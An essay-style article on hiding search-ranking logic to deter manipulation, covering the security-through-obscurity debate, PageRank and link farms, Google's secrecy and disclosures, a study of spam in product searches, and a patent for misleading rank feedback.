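# Hiding ranking logic to prevent manipulation in search engines and AI systems

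## Hidden ranking logic and the debate over security through obscurity

Algorithmic obfuscation is the practice of hiding or blurring how a system ranks items or makes decisions, to make it harder to manipulate. Web search engines are the best-known example. Search companies tell the public roughly what they reward but keep the actual formula secret. Operators of social media feeds, spam filters and credit-scoring models do something similar, as do operators of answer engines, which are AI systems that retrieve web pages and write answers from them.

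"Security through obscurity" means relying on an adversary's ignorance of how a system works, and computer security specialists mostly use the term as a criticism. But that criticism grew out of work on ciphers and software, and a ranking formula differs from a cipher in some ways that strengthen the case for secrecy and others that weaken it.

### From signals to an order

No search engine can measure directly whether a page deserves to come first. It measures ranking signals instead: properties of a page or source that tend to go along with quality, such as the number of other pages that link to it, a match between its title and the query, or its loading speed. In the simplest design the engine multiplies each signal x by a weight w, adds up the results and sorts the pages by the total:

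score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An invented search engine scores pages on three signals, each running from 0 to 1, with weights of 0.6 for links, 0.3 for the title and 0.1 for speed. Page A has 0.5 for links, 1.0 for its title and 0.5 for speed, which gives 0.65. Page B has 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9, which gives 0.66, so B ranks first. If A's owner knows the weights, they can work out that raising the link signal from 0.5 to 0.52 would put A ahead, while speed alone would have to rise from 0.5 to more than 0.6. An owner who doesn't know the weights may spend a month on speed. Real engines use far more signals, combine many of them through learned models rather than a plain sum, and add rules on top. One common type of rule demotes any page whose spam score, the engine's internal estimate of how likely the page is to be spam, passes some threshold.

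Buying links to outrank another page would be gaming, which means changing what a system measures to get a better result without deserving it. Almost anyone with something to sell can gain from it, because a higher position brings visitors, who bring sales or advertising income. *Q&A with Amit Singhal*, a post on the blog The Noisy Channel, covers a 2008 talk by Google's head of search quality. In the comments, a reader who had worked at Microsoft recalled that spammers read the papers on spam that Microsoft published. The commenter expected spammers to try to manipulate any ranking system, because billions were at stake. Another reader doubted that counting visits instead of links would help, since "traffic farms" would replace link farms.

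An operator can hide several parts of a ranking system. Hiding the list of signals leaves manipulators unsure what to change, and hiding the weights leaves them unsure which change would raise a page's rank most. If they don't know the thresholds, they can't tell how far they can go before a penalty, and if they can't see a page's spam score, they don't know how close it already is to one. It is also worth hiding when the formula changes, so that someone whose page drops after an edit can't tell whether the edit or a new formula caused it.

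### Withholding, misleading and moving

Operators obscure their ranking logic in three ways. They can simply not publish it. They can give misleading feedback, so that outsiders see results but learn little from them; Google has patented such a method. Or they can change the logic often, so that what outsiders learn soon becomes outdated.

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, examined physical equivalents of security through obscurity in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), a draft that predates most of the argument about search. He starts with a pit covered with leaves on a path to a house. The pit works very well against the first trespasser, badly against the second, who has seen the hole or heard about it from the first, and not at all once somebody posts its location on the internet. The defender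 can respond by filling in old pits and digging new ones at unpredictable times, which makes even a perfect map of last week's pits worthless. If trespassers start testing the ground with long sticks, the defender can use a cover firm enough to hold against a stick but weak enough to give way under a person.

The unmarked pit corresponds to withholding information, the fresh pits to frequent changes, and the firm cover to misleading feedback, since an attacker who probes the ground wrongly concludes that it is safe. Swire adds a hidden camera, which differs from all the pits because an attacker can walk past it many times without learning it is there. A search engine that secretly records suspicious pages or discounts bought links is using something closer to the camera than to the pits.

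Keeping ranking logic secret takes almost no effort until it leaks, and then the defense may fail completely. Changing the logic repeatedly takes continual work. Misleading manipulators about how the ranking works also deceives honest site owners who want to know whether their improvements helped.

### Kerckhoffs, Shannon and the case for openness

The argument against relying on secrecy goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published two journal articles on military cryptography in 1883. *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* gives his six requirements for a military cipher. The second, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The correspondents instead keep a key secret, and the third requirement is that they must be able to change it at will.

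Kerckhoffs had a practical reason, which was that the enemy eventually obtains a cipher system. Cedarville University's *Invitation to Cybersecurity* lists the usual routes as mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering. Claude Shannon, whose *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) set out the general mathematical structure of such systems, made the same point in a maxim that Tel Aviv University's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* quotes as "The enemy knows the system." Under both versions, designers can keep a design secret, but they must assume the enemy has it and make the system secure anyway.

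The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the same advice for ordinary computers. In server guidance (document 800-123) that Harbeck and Young quote in their discussion of mainframe security, NIST advises that security should not depend on the secrecy of "the implementation or its components". Another argument against secrecy is that it can leave flaws undiscovered. In a 2002 paper for the Internet Society, Bellovin and Bush point to the long history of cryptography, in which open analysis kept exposing weaknesses that the original designers had missed.

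For a long time this rested on experience more than proof. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, offer what they describe as the first rigorous model of it. Their players hunt for flaws in computer systems. Good players report what they find and bad ones exploit it, and the bad ones earn more, so a find is worth V_B to a bad player and a smaller V_G to a good one. Examining an open system costs nothing, while examining a closed one costs k. If several players pick the same system, each one's chance of finding the flaw first is their own skill weight divided by the sum of everybody's. A player therefore goes for the closed system only when

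V × (chance of winning the closed system − chance of winning the open one) > k.

In an invented example, the reward for winning is V_B = 10 for a bad player and V_G = 4 for a good one, and entering the closed system has a cost of k = 2. A bad player will enter if doing so raises the chance of winning by at least 0.2, whereas a good player needs an increase of at least 0.5. The closed system therefore attracts fewer hunters, and a larger share of them are bad. The two-player result requires V_B to be at least 2k, because a higher cost may keep everyone out. For the larger versions, Park and Park prove that closed systems are more likely than open ones to fall first to a bad player, as long as there are enough players and the very large rewards go disproportionately to the bad ones.

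The model seems to apply only partly to ranking. Good players matter in the model because somebody fixes the bugs they report. A site owner who discovers that links carry a lot of weight hasn't found a bug, and the search company already knows that people buy links, so the main benefit of openness mostly disappears. The selection effect still seems to apply, because learning a hidden formula costs money that the people with the most to gain will pay and honest owners of small sites generally won't.

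### Why a formula is not a key

Kerckhoffs's third requirement is easy to overlook, but it may be the most important of the six for ranking. A key is an arbitrary string, and any random string of the right length works equally well. If a key leaks, the correspondents can choose a new one and the cipher works as before. The stolen key still opens old messages, but not those sent after the change.

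A leaked ranking formula is hard to replace because its weights reflect facts about the web. Designers gave links a large weight because links tended to point to good pages, and a leak doesn't change that. Choosing new weights at random would lock out manipulators but ruin the results for everyone else. To replace the formula properly, designers would have to find other signals that track quality about as well, and the number of those is limited. Small adjustments are easier, since an operator can shift a spam threshold by a few per cent without much harm, but a manipulator who knows the old threshold also knows roughly where to look for the new one.

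The demand to "just follow Kerckhoffs" is harder to meet in search than in cryptography because a search engine has no obvious part that could play the role of the key. When the blogger behind The Noisy Channel raised the maxim with Singhal at a 2008 talk, Singhal answered that the subjectivity of relevance makes it harder to open up than security. The blogger wasn't persuaded, and the lack of a key does seem a stronger reply, since it applies whether or not relevance is subjective. Researchers have tried to build secret keys into some AI systems with this gap in mind.

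### When disclosure helps the attacker

Swire returned to the subject in 2004 with a model meant to determine when cryptographers are right that disclosure helps security and when soldiers are right that "loose lips sink ships". Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the model, which distinguishes four cases by how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Disclosure could help attackers by alerting them to a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and defenders by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them to the problem.

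| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Disclosure suits open-source software because outsiders improve the design and a program's many users need to hear about the fix. It does not suit an army, which can identify its own people and order them to change the defences without making the change public.

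Swire then explains why computer security so often favors openness. Secrecy protects well against a first attack but poorly against attackers who can easily try again and learn each time, as they can with firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms. He uses "uniqueness" to mean how close an attack is to a first attempt, and secrecy is more useful when uniqueness is high. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) highlights the variable L, which stands for how much an attacker learns from each attack, and notes that the model rates its factors as high or low without assigning numbers.

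In *Re: Security & Obscurity*, a post to the Full Disclosure mailing list, the security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) argues that Swire's analysis is unsound. He objects that Swire never defines "effective" and conflates two meanings of "attack". A researcher who attacks a program usually works on a copy at home and can reset it as often as necessary. Nobody is watching and nothing is at stake, so it makes little sense to count these attacks the way one would count raids on a fort.

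Aitel makes an exception, however, for web applications, which are among the few targets that people have to study while they run on somebody else's machines. Search engines are a clear example. A manipulator cannot run a private copy of Google and reset it at will. Each experiment happens on the operator's machines, where the operator can watch it, and the manipulator has to wait for the engine to read the changed page. The number of attempts and how much each one reveals therefore matter for ranking, and Swire's framework fits better here than in the cases he was arguing about with Aitel.

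Publishing the weights would help manipulators a great deal. It would help the defence somewhat, since outside researchers might suggest better signals, but one company controls the ranking and does not need to spread a patch to millions of users. This points to the military cell of Swire's model, which favours secrecy. Yet attacks on rankings take little effort and are endlessly repeated, which is Swire's condition for secrecy to fail, so the operator is unlikely to keep the weights secret despite having good reason to try.

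### Pavlovic's lock and key

The computer scientist Dusko Pavlovic disputes Kerckhoffs's principle more directly. *Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) borrows game theory's distinction between a player's secrets and a player's type. A poker player's secrets are the cards in hand, and the type is the player's appetite for risk and habits of play. In games of imperfect information only the secrets are private, while in games of incomplete information the types are private too. For a cipher, the key is the secret and the algorithm is the type. Kerckhoffs and Shannon in effect tell defenders to assume that attackers already know their type. Pavlovic argues that security is a game of incomplete information, and that defenders can improve their odds by studying the attacker's type and obscuring their own.

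He illustrates it with two players who have equal forces to spread along equally long territorial borders. A defender who only pushes back wherever the attacker pushes will lose, because the attacker can see where the border is most thinly defended and strikes there next. A defender who gives up a little ground as bait can watch the attacker's moves inside it and wins in the long run. Pavlovic calls the picture very crude. It has the attacker take every bait and requires the defender to start with ground to spare.

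Still, part of the argument fits web search fairly well. An attacker outside a system needs only one way in, while the defender must guard them all. Once inside, the attacker must hide every sign of the intrusion, because the defender needs only one to detect it. A search company takes in the whole web and can compare millions of pages, so a link farm has to look natural in every respect. This advantage comes from what the company can observe, so at least part of it would remain if the ranking formula were public.

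Pavlovic concedes that reverse engineering works too often for anyone to count on its being hard, and that theorists have shown that some programs cannot run without disclosing their code. Every DVD carried its own decryption key, so the copy protection depended on people not knowing where to look, and it failed once they found the key. He instead proposes making attacks hard to devise even for someone who has read the code. To formalize this, he takes the shortest program that turns the system's code into the attack's code and measures how long it runs. A system is "logically secure" if this running time is long for every possible attack.

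Ranking formulas would do badly on this measure, because anyone who knows a ranking rule nearly knows how to abuse it. Someone who learns that links raise the score, for example, can easily work out that buying links would help. That is a reason, if an unwelcome one, to keep the formulas secret. CERIAS, the security research centre at Purdue University, takes a middle position that seems about right here. It says obscurity "actually works in many cases" and is not bad in itself, but operators should not depend on it as their primary protection.

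### What probing costs

Swire's L can be quantified in a simple case of probing, which means learning hidden logic by changing inputs and watching the outputs. Suppose an engine demotes every page on which some signal, say the share of repeated keywords, exceeds a hidden threshold between 0 and 1. The manipulator publishes a page at 0.5 and checks whether it is demoted. If it is, the threshold lies below 0.5 and the next test is at 0.25; otherwise, the next test is at 0.75. Each probe halves the interval containing the threshold, so after n probes its width is 1/2ⁿ. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten probes narrow the interval to a width of about 0.001. Locating 200 independent thresholds this precisely takes about 200 × 10 = 2,000 probes.

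Those 200 thresholds, at ten bits each, amount to 2,000 bits of secret. A common encryption key has only 128 bits but is far safer. A wrong guess at the key of a sound cipher gives no hint of how close it was, so the attacker must expect to make around 2¹²⁷ guesses, a number with 39 digits. The thresholds can be found one at a time, because the manipulator learns from each answer whether to go higher or lower.

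The figure of 2,000 mainly assumes that the answers contain no noise and that the manipulator can vary one signal without changing the others. Neither assumption holds in real ranking systems. A page's position also depends on competitors' edits to their own pages, the searcher's location and when the engine last read the page. An operator who deliberately adds delay or randomness forces manipulators to repeat their tests. Adding a paragraph to a page changes its length, keyword share and loading time at the same time. Signals also interact, so a burst of new links may help an old site and hurt a new one. Two hundred signals form 19,900 pairs, and if each pair had its own threshold, the same method would need 199,000 probes. The calculation also assumes that the manipulator knows which 200 signals to test and that the thresholds stay fixed during testing.

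Some features of real systems reduce the probing required, though. A search engine returns an ordered list, and ten results can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, so one answer can carry up to nearly 22 bits, compared with one bit for a yes or no. Manipulators can also divide the work, and 200 of them who share their findings need only ten probes each. Most don't want to learn the full ranking logic, and a spammer who cares about a single threshold can stop after ten probes.

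### Four questions for any hidden ranking system

The value of secrecy in a particular case depends on the answers to four questions.

- What does the operator hide? A list of signals, a set of weights and a spam score protect against different things, and a replaceable key would be worth more than any of them.
- How cheaply can an outsider probe it? This depends on the price of one test, on how much each answer gives away, and on whether the operator can see the testing and respond.
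- What would a leak cost? If the operator can change the exposed part by the next morning, very little. If it encodes something lasting about which pages are good, the damage may go on for years.
- Who else is kept in the dark? Honest site owners, users and researchers know no more than the spammers do, and often less, since they have less reason to pay for probing. Swire expected companies with monopoly power to hide more than is good for society, so an operator's own judgement that secrecy is necessary shouldn't settle the matter.

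## Google's secret ranking formula

Google started at Stanford University, and its founders at first explained publicly how it worked. In their 1998 paper *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page complained that companies did most of the work on search engines and published few technical details, which left the technology "largely a black art". They wanted to bring more of this work into academic research. Ten years later, a Google vice president called the company's ranking algorithms its "crown jewels" and wrote that Google deliberately kept them secret.

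### PageRank and link farms

The best-known part of the 1998 design was PageRank, which scores a page by the links that point to it. A link counts for more if it comes from a page with a high PageRank, and for less if that page also links to many others. If pages T₁ to Tₙ link to page A, and C(T) is the number of links going out of page T, then

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ))

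Brin and Page usually set d to 0.85. Every score depends on other scores, so the computer starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change. Brin and Page explained the scores by imagining a "random surfer" who keeps clicking links, sometimes gets bored, and starts again on a random page. The more often the surfer lands on a page, the higher its PageRank. On a web where every page links somewhere, the formula as written gives an average score of 1.

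PageRank was meant to resist manipulation by relying on links from other pages, since anyone can repeat a keyword on their own page. In *Adversarial Web Search*, a survey of web spam research, Castillo and Davison (2010) note that early Google claimed to be immune to human tampering, and that spammers worked out how to manipulate PageRank once the engine became popular. Their main tool was the link farm, a set of pages that link to each other to raise the ranking of some of them. One spammer may own the whole farm, or several site owners may agree to exchange links regardless of merit.

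For example, a spammer could create 100 pages that nobody else links to, each with a single link to the page being promoted. Each has the minimum score of 0.15 and passes on 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. The promoted page therefore scores 0.15 + 100 × 0.1275 = 12.9, nearly thirteen times the average. If it links back to all 100 pages, they raise each other's scores and it reaches about 46.5. Links from real sites add much more, which is why spammers also leave links in the comments on other people's blogs. A page with a PageRank of 50 and ten outgoing links passes on 4.25 through each of them, as much as 33 of the spammer's pages.

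The spammer doesn't need to know the value of d for any of this, only that links count. If Google had secretly set d to 0.5, the farm without return links would have lifted the page to 25.5 instead of 12.9. Castillo and Davison cite a study in which Eiron and colleagues ranked 100 million pages by PageRank alone, without the other signals and spam filters of a commercial engine, and found that 11 of the top 20 owed their position to link manipulation.

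"Google bombs" took even less technical knowledge. The 1998 paper had disclosed that Google associates a link's clickable words, called anchor text, with the page the link points to. During the 2004 US presidential election, bloggers used the words "miserable failure" to link to George W. Bush's home page, and the page became the first result for that phrase in several search engines. *Manipulating search engine algorithms* (2007) treats such campaigns as the public challenging Google's ranking. Google eventually revised its ranking system to deal with them.

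One defence in the 1998 paper would have worked even against spammers who had read it. Brin and Page suggested that the bored surfer could restart from one chosen page or group of pages instead of a random one. A surfer who only restarts from trusted pages never reaches a farm that nobody links to, so the farm's 100 pages score zero and have nothing to pass on. A link planted on a page the surfer does reach still passes on its share, so Brin and Page were too optimistic in thinking this could make it "nearly impossible" to mislead the system deliberately. But their defence shows that a ranking method can be public and still resist one kind of attack.

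### Competition and abuse

In June 2004 Google told site owners, on a page of "Facts & Fiction", that linking schemes do not increase a site's PageRank and often do more harm than good. The published formula implies that such schemes do increase PageRank. Google may already have been discounting these links, but site owners had no way to check. By February 2005 Google's guidelines for site owners banned both link schemes and unauthorized programs that check rankings. Google said such programs use up computing resources, but the ban also made large-scale automated probing a breach of its terms.

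Udi Manber, Google's vice president of engineering in charge of search quality, defended the secrecy in *Introduction to Google Search Quality* in May 2008. He admitted that people knew surprisingly little about ranking at Google and wrote that this was "by design" (Manber, 2008). He gave two reasons, "competition and abuse". He argued that no company wants to share its recipes with competitors, and that a formula that was too accessible would be easier to game. He conceded that security through obscurity is "never the strongest measure" and said Google did not rely on it exclusively. He still maintained that it prevented a lot of abuse, though he gave no figures.

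Keeping a formula from competitors and keeping it from spammers require different amounts of secrecy. A competitor would want the whole formula, including the code and the trained models, while someone who sells links may only need to know whether a certain kind of link still counts. A company would have reason to hide its formula from competitors even if secrecy did nothing against spam, so the fact that Google has kept its formula secret for so long is only weak evidence that secrecy stops manipulation.

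Daniel Tunkelang, the blogger who challenged Amit Singhal over security through obscurity that same spring, worked at Endeca, which sold search software to businesses. They spoke at ECIR 2008, a European conference on information retrieval. Singhal argued that relevance is subjective, but he also agreed that finding an equivalent of "security by design" for relevance was an interesting challenge, which he left to the audience. Tunkelang replied on his blog, The Noisy Channel, that web search engines rank results without regard to who is searching, and that subjectivity should make manipulation easier to resist.

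His first point soon looked doubtful, because Manber's post listed "personalized models" among the parts of Google's ranking. The second is more interesting, because if each searcher's preferences changed the order of results, a spammer would face millions of rankings instead of one, and those preferences would work a little like the key that ranking otherwise lacks. Subjectivity also doesn't rule out a public method. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), the companion report to the Stanford paper, opens by calling a page's importance "an inherently subjective matter" and then describes a mechanical way of measuring it.

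Tunkelang wanted search engines to give users more control, and he offered Endeca's transparency as an example. He conceded that Endeca's clients generally had no adversarial relationship with their own data. This weakens the example considerably, because a method that works on a company's own catalogue hasn't been tested against people who make money by manipulating rankings.

Google had to defend itself again in 2010, when the European Commission opened a preliminary inquiry into competition complaints, some of which accused the company of being opaque about ranking. Matt Cutts, an engineer on the search quality team, replied in *Google, transparency and our not-so-secret formula*, which Google (2010) published on its Europe Blog. Cutts argued that the formula was hardly secret, because the Stanford paper described PageRank and several other signals, and Google had since published hundreds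 of research papers. Its staff had also been talking to site owners for years. One representative had posted more than 2,800 times on the forum WebmasterWorld, and another, who advised on advertising, about 5,000 times. Cutts defended keeping the remaining details secret, arguing that spammers who knew all of them could more easily fill the results with irrelevant pages.

Part of this defence is weak. Brin and Page wrote the paper at Stanford to advance academic research, and by Manber's account PageRank had since become one part of "a much larger system". Even with hundreds of research papers, readers can't tell which of the published methods the live engine uses. Cutts made a stronger case about the dangers of full disclosure, and Tunkelang, who had by then joined Google, agreed with him on that point. Tunkelang still hoped for an alternative to obscurity but thought that publishing everything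 would, for the time being, hurt users more than help them.

### What Google discloses

Google tells outsiders much more about what it wants than about how it measures it. It has published rules against spam for more than twenty years. It also uses trained evaluators to judge its results, and Google (2008) described how they sometimes compare two sets of results side by side. According to Nozzle's *how google engineers decide what changes to make to the algorithm*, the raters' guidelines ran to 168 pages in 2019, and Google says that when people wonder why it is doing something, it is often trying to make results look more like what the guidelines describe.

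Publishing the guidelines is less risky than publishing the formula. Google wants site owners to follow the guidelines and write more useful pages, whereas someone who knows the formula can raise a page's score without improving the page. Still, spammers can fake some of the qualities that raters look for.

Google also gives site owners some information about their own sites. In the comments on Tunkelang's post, the reader who had worked at Microsoft said that Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's Live Search offered tools that showed owners whether spam filters had affected their sites. To use the tools, owners had to register themselves and their sites. This seems a sensible compromise because it helps people who are willing to identify themselves, although a spammer can register too.

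Antitrust litigation has since made more of the design public. In January 2025 the Google engineer Pandu Nayak explained the ranking system on a call with an expert in the US government's case, and a redacted set of notes became an exhibit, the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). According to the notes, Google uses over 100 raw signals and combines them into a smaller number of top-level signals, such as Q*, its measure of a page's quality. Each top-level signal has the form

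signal = a₁ log x₁ + a₂ log x₂ + …

where the x's are raw signals. Google combines the top-level signals into one score, and further components called twiddlers can then reorder the selected results. PageRank still contributes to the quality signals. Another signal, Navboost, measures how often users click on a page for a given query, using the most recent 13 months of data.

The logarithms limit what a manipulator can gain by increasing a single signal. If one of the x's were the number of links, going from 10 links to 20 would add as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. The notes also describe the signals as monotonic, meaning that more of a signal always pushes a page's rank in the same direction, so a manipulator needs to learn that direction only once. But the notes give no weights, and the redactions hide the names of some signals, so a reader can learn the formula's general form but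 can't calculate any page's score.

Nayak also thought that outsiders could reconstruct part of the system without a leak. He said even a few hundred pairs of queries and results would let a competitor approximate certain signals and begin to recreate Google search. Google had an interest in saying so, because the call concerned court remedies that might expose its innovations to competitors. A competitor could also approximate the ranking without knowing where a particular spam penalty begins. But if Nayak is even partly right, outsiders can learn more from the results page than Manber's reference to crown jewels suggests.

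### Constant change

Google also changes its ranking constantly. Manber reported more than 450 improvements in 2007, or about nine a week. The yearly number of changes grew to 1,653 in 2016, according to Search Engine Land's *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year*, and to roughly 3,600 in 2019, according to Google. Search Engine Journal reports that over 700,000 tests led to more than 4,700 changes in 2023, or about 13 a day.

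These figures overstate how fast the ranking itself changes. Search Engine Roundtable pointed out that nobody outside Google knows how many of the 3,234 changes in 2018 affected the core ranking and how many altered things like font sizes. Manber's examples from 2007 ranged from the handling of Hebrew acronyms to a significant revision of PageRank.

Even so, changing the formula makes probing harder. Suppose a spammer needs ten tests to find a threshold and has to wait three days each time for Google to read the altered page. The tests take 30 days, during which Google would have made about 39 changes at the 2007 rate and nearly 390 at the 2023 rate. Most would have nothing to do with the threshold, but the spammer can't tell which ones do. According to Manber, most changes were meant to improve relevance, so the confusion they cause spammers is largely a by-product.

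Constant change does much less to make general knowledge of the formula obsolete. Google has revised PageRank and added other signals, but links still counted in 2025, 27 years after Brin and Page published the idea. Nayak gave the example of content farms. Google used a signal called Anchor, based partly on how many other pages linked to a page, and advertisers built large sites full of useless pages to attract search traffic and show ads. Google's engineers responded with new signals for quality but kept links in the formula.

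### The market for ranking advice

The size of the search engine optimization (SEO) industry suggests that secrecy has not kept outsiders from influencing rankings. Confino (2024), in *‘It’s the worst quality results on Google I’ve seen in my 14-year career’*, cites an estimate by the market research company IBISWorld that put the industry at $76 billion in 2023. Much of this work is legitimate, such as making a site load faster or describing its pages clearly, and Google encourages it.

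The size of the industry doesn't prove that its advice works. In 2004 Google's *Search Engine Optimizers* included a testimonial from the owner of a limousine company who had joined a linking program after nearly a year of emails promoting it. The program used hidden links, and Google removed his site from the index within a week. Google chose the story to make a point, but the problem is real. Secrecy supports a market for both good and bad advice, because customers who can't see the formula have trouble telling them apart.

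Secrecy also harms honest site owners. In a reply to Manber's post, *Google search transparency?*, one annoyed site owner complained that many sites, and even companies, ended up "damaged or destroyed without even knowing what hit them", but gave no count of such cases. Castillo and Davison note that most sites find it difficult and slow to recover after a search engine blacklists them, and that engines don't disclose the exact conditions for their penalties.

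Spammers face the same uncertainty. Castillo and Davison describe spammers' best strategy as trying to game any signal they believe an engine uses. Spammers began with keywords, then moved on to links, then to comments and wikis, and later to fake user activity. This wastes effort, which can matter because the margins are thin. Singhal estimated in 2005 that a spammer earned about $6 per sale of Viagra. At a hypothetical rate of one sale per 10,000 visits, a million visits would bring in $600, and a month spent on the wrong signal could wipe out the profit. Secrecy could therefore reduce spam even if it never hid the formula completely.

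Much spam still remained. Castillo and Davison cite random samples from a large search engine in which 70% of .biz pages, 35% of .us pages and 20% of .com pages were spam. They expected the top results to contain a higher share of spam, because spammers target those first.

### A year of product searches

In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues studied how spammers and search engines competed over a year. They wrote 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They first ran the queries in August 2022, then repeated them about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. Google made eleven substantial updates to its ranking during that period.

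For comparison, the researchers ran the queries on ChatNoir, a search engine built for research. It uses BM25, a published formula that matches the words of a query to the words of a page, and it searched a fixed collection of 200 million popular web pages. The researchers looked for affiliate links, which earn a site a commission when a reader buys something, and sorted the sites that appeared most often into categories by hand.

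| Search engine | Pages with affiliate links | Frequent sites classed as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 4 of 45 |
| Bing | 42% | 14 of 62 |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 19 of 62 |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 1 of 30 |

Only 2.35% of pages in the whole collection had affiliate links. In the commercial results, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links and more repetitive language on average. These averages at each rank don't predict where any single page will appear. An affiliate link also doesn't by itself make a page spam, and the two researchers who classified the sites agreed on only 76% of them. They disagreed on whether seven sites were magazines or "review farms", which produce low-effort reviews in bulk, and whether five were review farms or spam.

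Spam sites often disappeared from Google's results within two weeks of an update, and the number of affiliate links fell, then gradually rose again before the next one. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that the search engines seemed to be losing to spammers, but that Google's results had improved somewhat over the year. A Google spokesperson told Confino that the study covered only product reviews and did not reflect the overall quality of search. That objection is fair, since the researchers chose product reviews because the money involved makes them especially vulnerable to manipulation.

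ChatNoir, whose formula is public, probably had less spam in the table because hardly anyone shops with it, so spammers had no reason to target it. Its collection was also fixed and smaller than the live web, and reviews made up only 39% of its results, compared with 54% for Google. Comparing Google with Bing also reveals little about the effect of secrecy, because both hide their formulas. Bing said less about its updates and returned more spam, but the two companies also differ in their spam filters and in how heavily spammers target them.

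The changes over time can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of the other defences, because every update changed Google's formula but kept it secret. The study also measures only the spam that got through, while the main benefit Manber claimed for secrecy is that it stops abuse from succeeding or discourages people from attempting it. A proper test would need two versions of the same engine, equally attractive to spammers, with only one formula made public. Search companies have little reason to run such a test, so accidental disclosures, such as the 2024 leak of Google's internal documentation, are probably the closest substitute.

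## Google's patent for misleading rank changes

Google's frequent updates confuse spammers mostly by accident. On June 30, 2005, the company applied for a patent on a way to confuse them deliberately, by showing misleading changes in a page's rank and watching how the owner reacts. The application led to two US patents, Koningstein's *Ranking documents* (8,244,722) in 2012 and 8,924,380 in 2014.

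In an ordinary search engine, a page's rank changes as soon as the engine recalculates it, so a spammer soon learns how an edit affected the rank. The inventor, Ross Koningstein, inserts a "transition rank" between the old rank and the new one. The transition rank may lag behind, move the wrong way, vary at random or do something else unexpected before it settles. In his formulas, "rank" means a score, so higher is better.

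### A mass on a spring

In the simplest version, the rank that the public sees moves like a mass attached to a spring and a damper:

d²P/dt² = k₁(R − P) − k₂ × dP/dt

P is the rank shown, R is the rank the engine has computed, and t is time. The first term on the right is the spring, which pulls harder the further P is from R. The second is the damper, which resists movement in proportion to its speed. A larger k₁ makes P respond faster, and a larger k₂ damps the response more. If k₂ is less than 2√k₁, P overshoots R and swings back.

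A second version makes the rank move the wrong way first. A hidden variable y follows the same equation as P did, and the engine shows

P = y − k₃ × dy/dt

Soon after a helpful edit, y is rising quickly but hasn't yet risen far, so the engine subtracts more than y has gained and the page drops. As y approaches R, it rises more slowly, the subtraction falls to zero, and the page ends up where it should be.

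In Koningstein's graphs both versions take about 70 days to settle, and in the second the page's rank is down for roughly the first 20. He also gives the example of spamming that raises a page's computed rank from 0.6 to 0.66. He doesn't give values for the constants, but k₁ = 0.01, k₂ = 0.2 and k₃ = 22, with time in days, come close to his timings and produce these ranks:

| Days after the edit | Ordinary engine | Damped version | Initially inverse version |
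|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.660 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 7 | 0.660 | 0.609 | 0.563 |
| 20 | 0.660 | 0.636 | 0.600 |
| 40 | 0.660 | 0.655 | 0.645 |
| 70 | 0.660 | 0.660 | 0.659 |

Suppose a spammer facing the inverse version buys links on day 0, sees the page near its lowest point on day 7, and removes them. With these constants, the rank returns to 0.6 within four days and keeps rising, to about 0.624 two weeks after the removal, before falling back to 0.6. The spammer has seen the page fall after adding links and rise after removing them, and will probably conclude that links hurt rankings.

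The engine can choose a function for each page separately, or for a whole site, a server or a group of pages with the same author or design. It can also choose at random, which protects the method against people who have read the patent. If every page got the inverse version, a spammer would know that an early drop meant an edit had helped. When a page may get either version, the spammer can't tell from an early drop whether the edit helped or hurt.

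### Watching the reaction

The misleading feedback also helps detect manipulators. A spammer whose page drops may undo the edit, especially if a client is complaining, and one whose page barely moves may add more keywords or links. Because the engine chose the feedback and its timing, it can check whether changes to the page follow. One reversal is weak evidence, so Koningstein relies on correlation over repeated attempts. If the evidence falls short of a threshold, the engine can add noise or larger swings to the page's rank and check again. Once the evidence is strong enough, the engine can ignore the spam or lower the page's rank, even to a negative value. It can also extend the penalty to the whole site or to pages that link to it.

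The 2012 patent has four independent claims, each of which defines on its own what competitors may not copy. All four include detecting manipulation and adjusting the page's rank in response, so they would not cover confusing spammers without trying to catch them.

Honest owners undo edits too, and there are probably many more of them. Suppose 1,000 owners edit their pages and 50 of them are manipulators. If 60% of the manipulators and 10% of the honest owners reverse their edits during a false drop, the engine flags 30 manipulators and 95 honest owners. If it waits for a second reversal and the odds stay the same, it flags 18 manipulators and about 10 honest owners. Waiting greatly reduces the number of honest owners flagged, but it misses 32 manipulators. The calculation also assumes that an owner's two reactions are independent, when a nervous owner who reversed one edit may well reverse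 the next.

A spammer who knows about the method can avoid detection by making one change and leaving the page alone for 70 days. The operator still benefits, because the spammer learns very slowly. This makes the method less vulnerable to leaks than a secret list of weights.

### What delay and noise do to testing

With a 70-day wait after each change, a tester can run only about five tests in a row per year on one page. The ten tests needed to find a hidden threshold by repeated halving would now take 700 days, or nearly two years.

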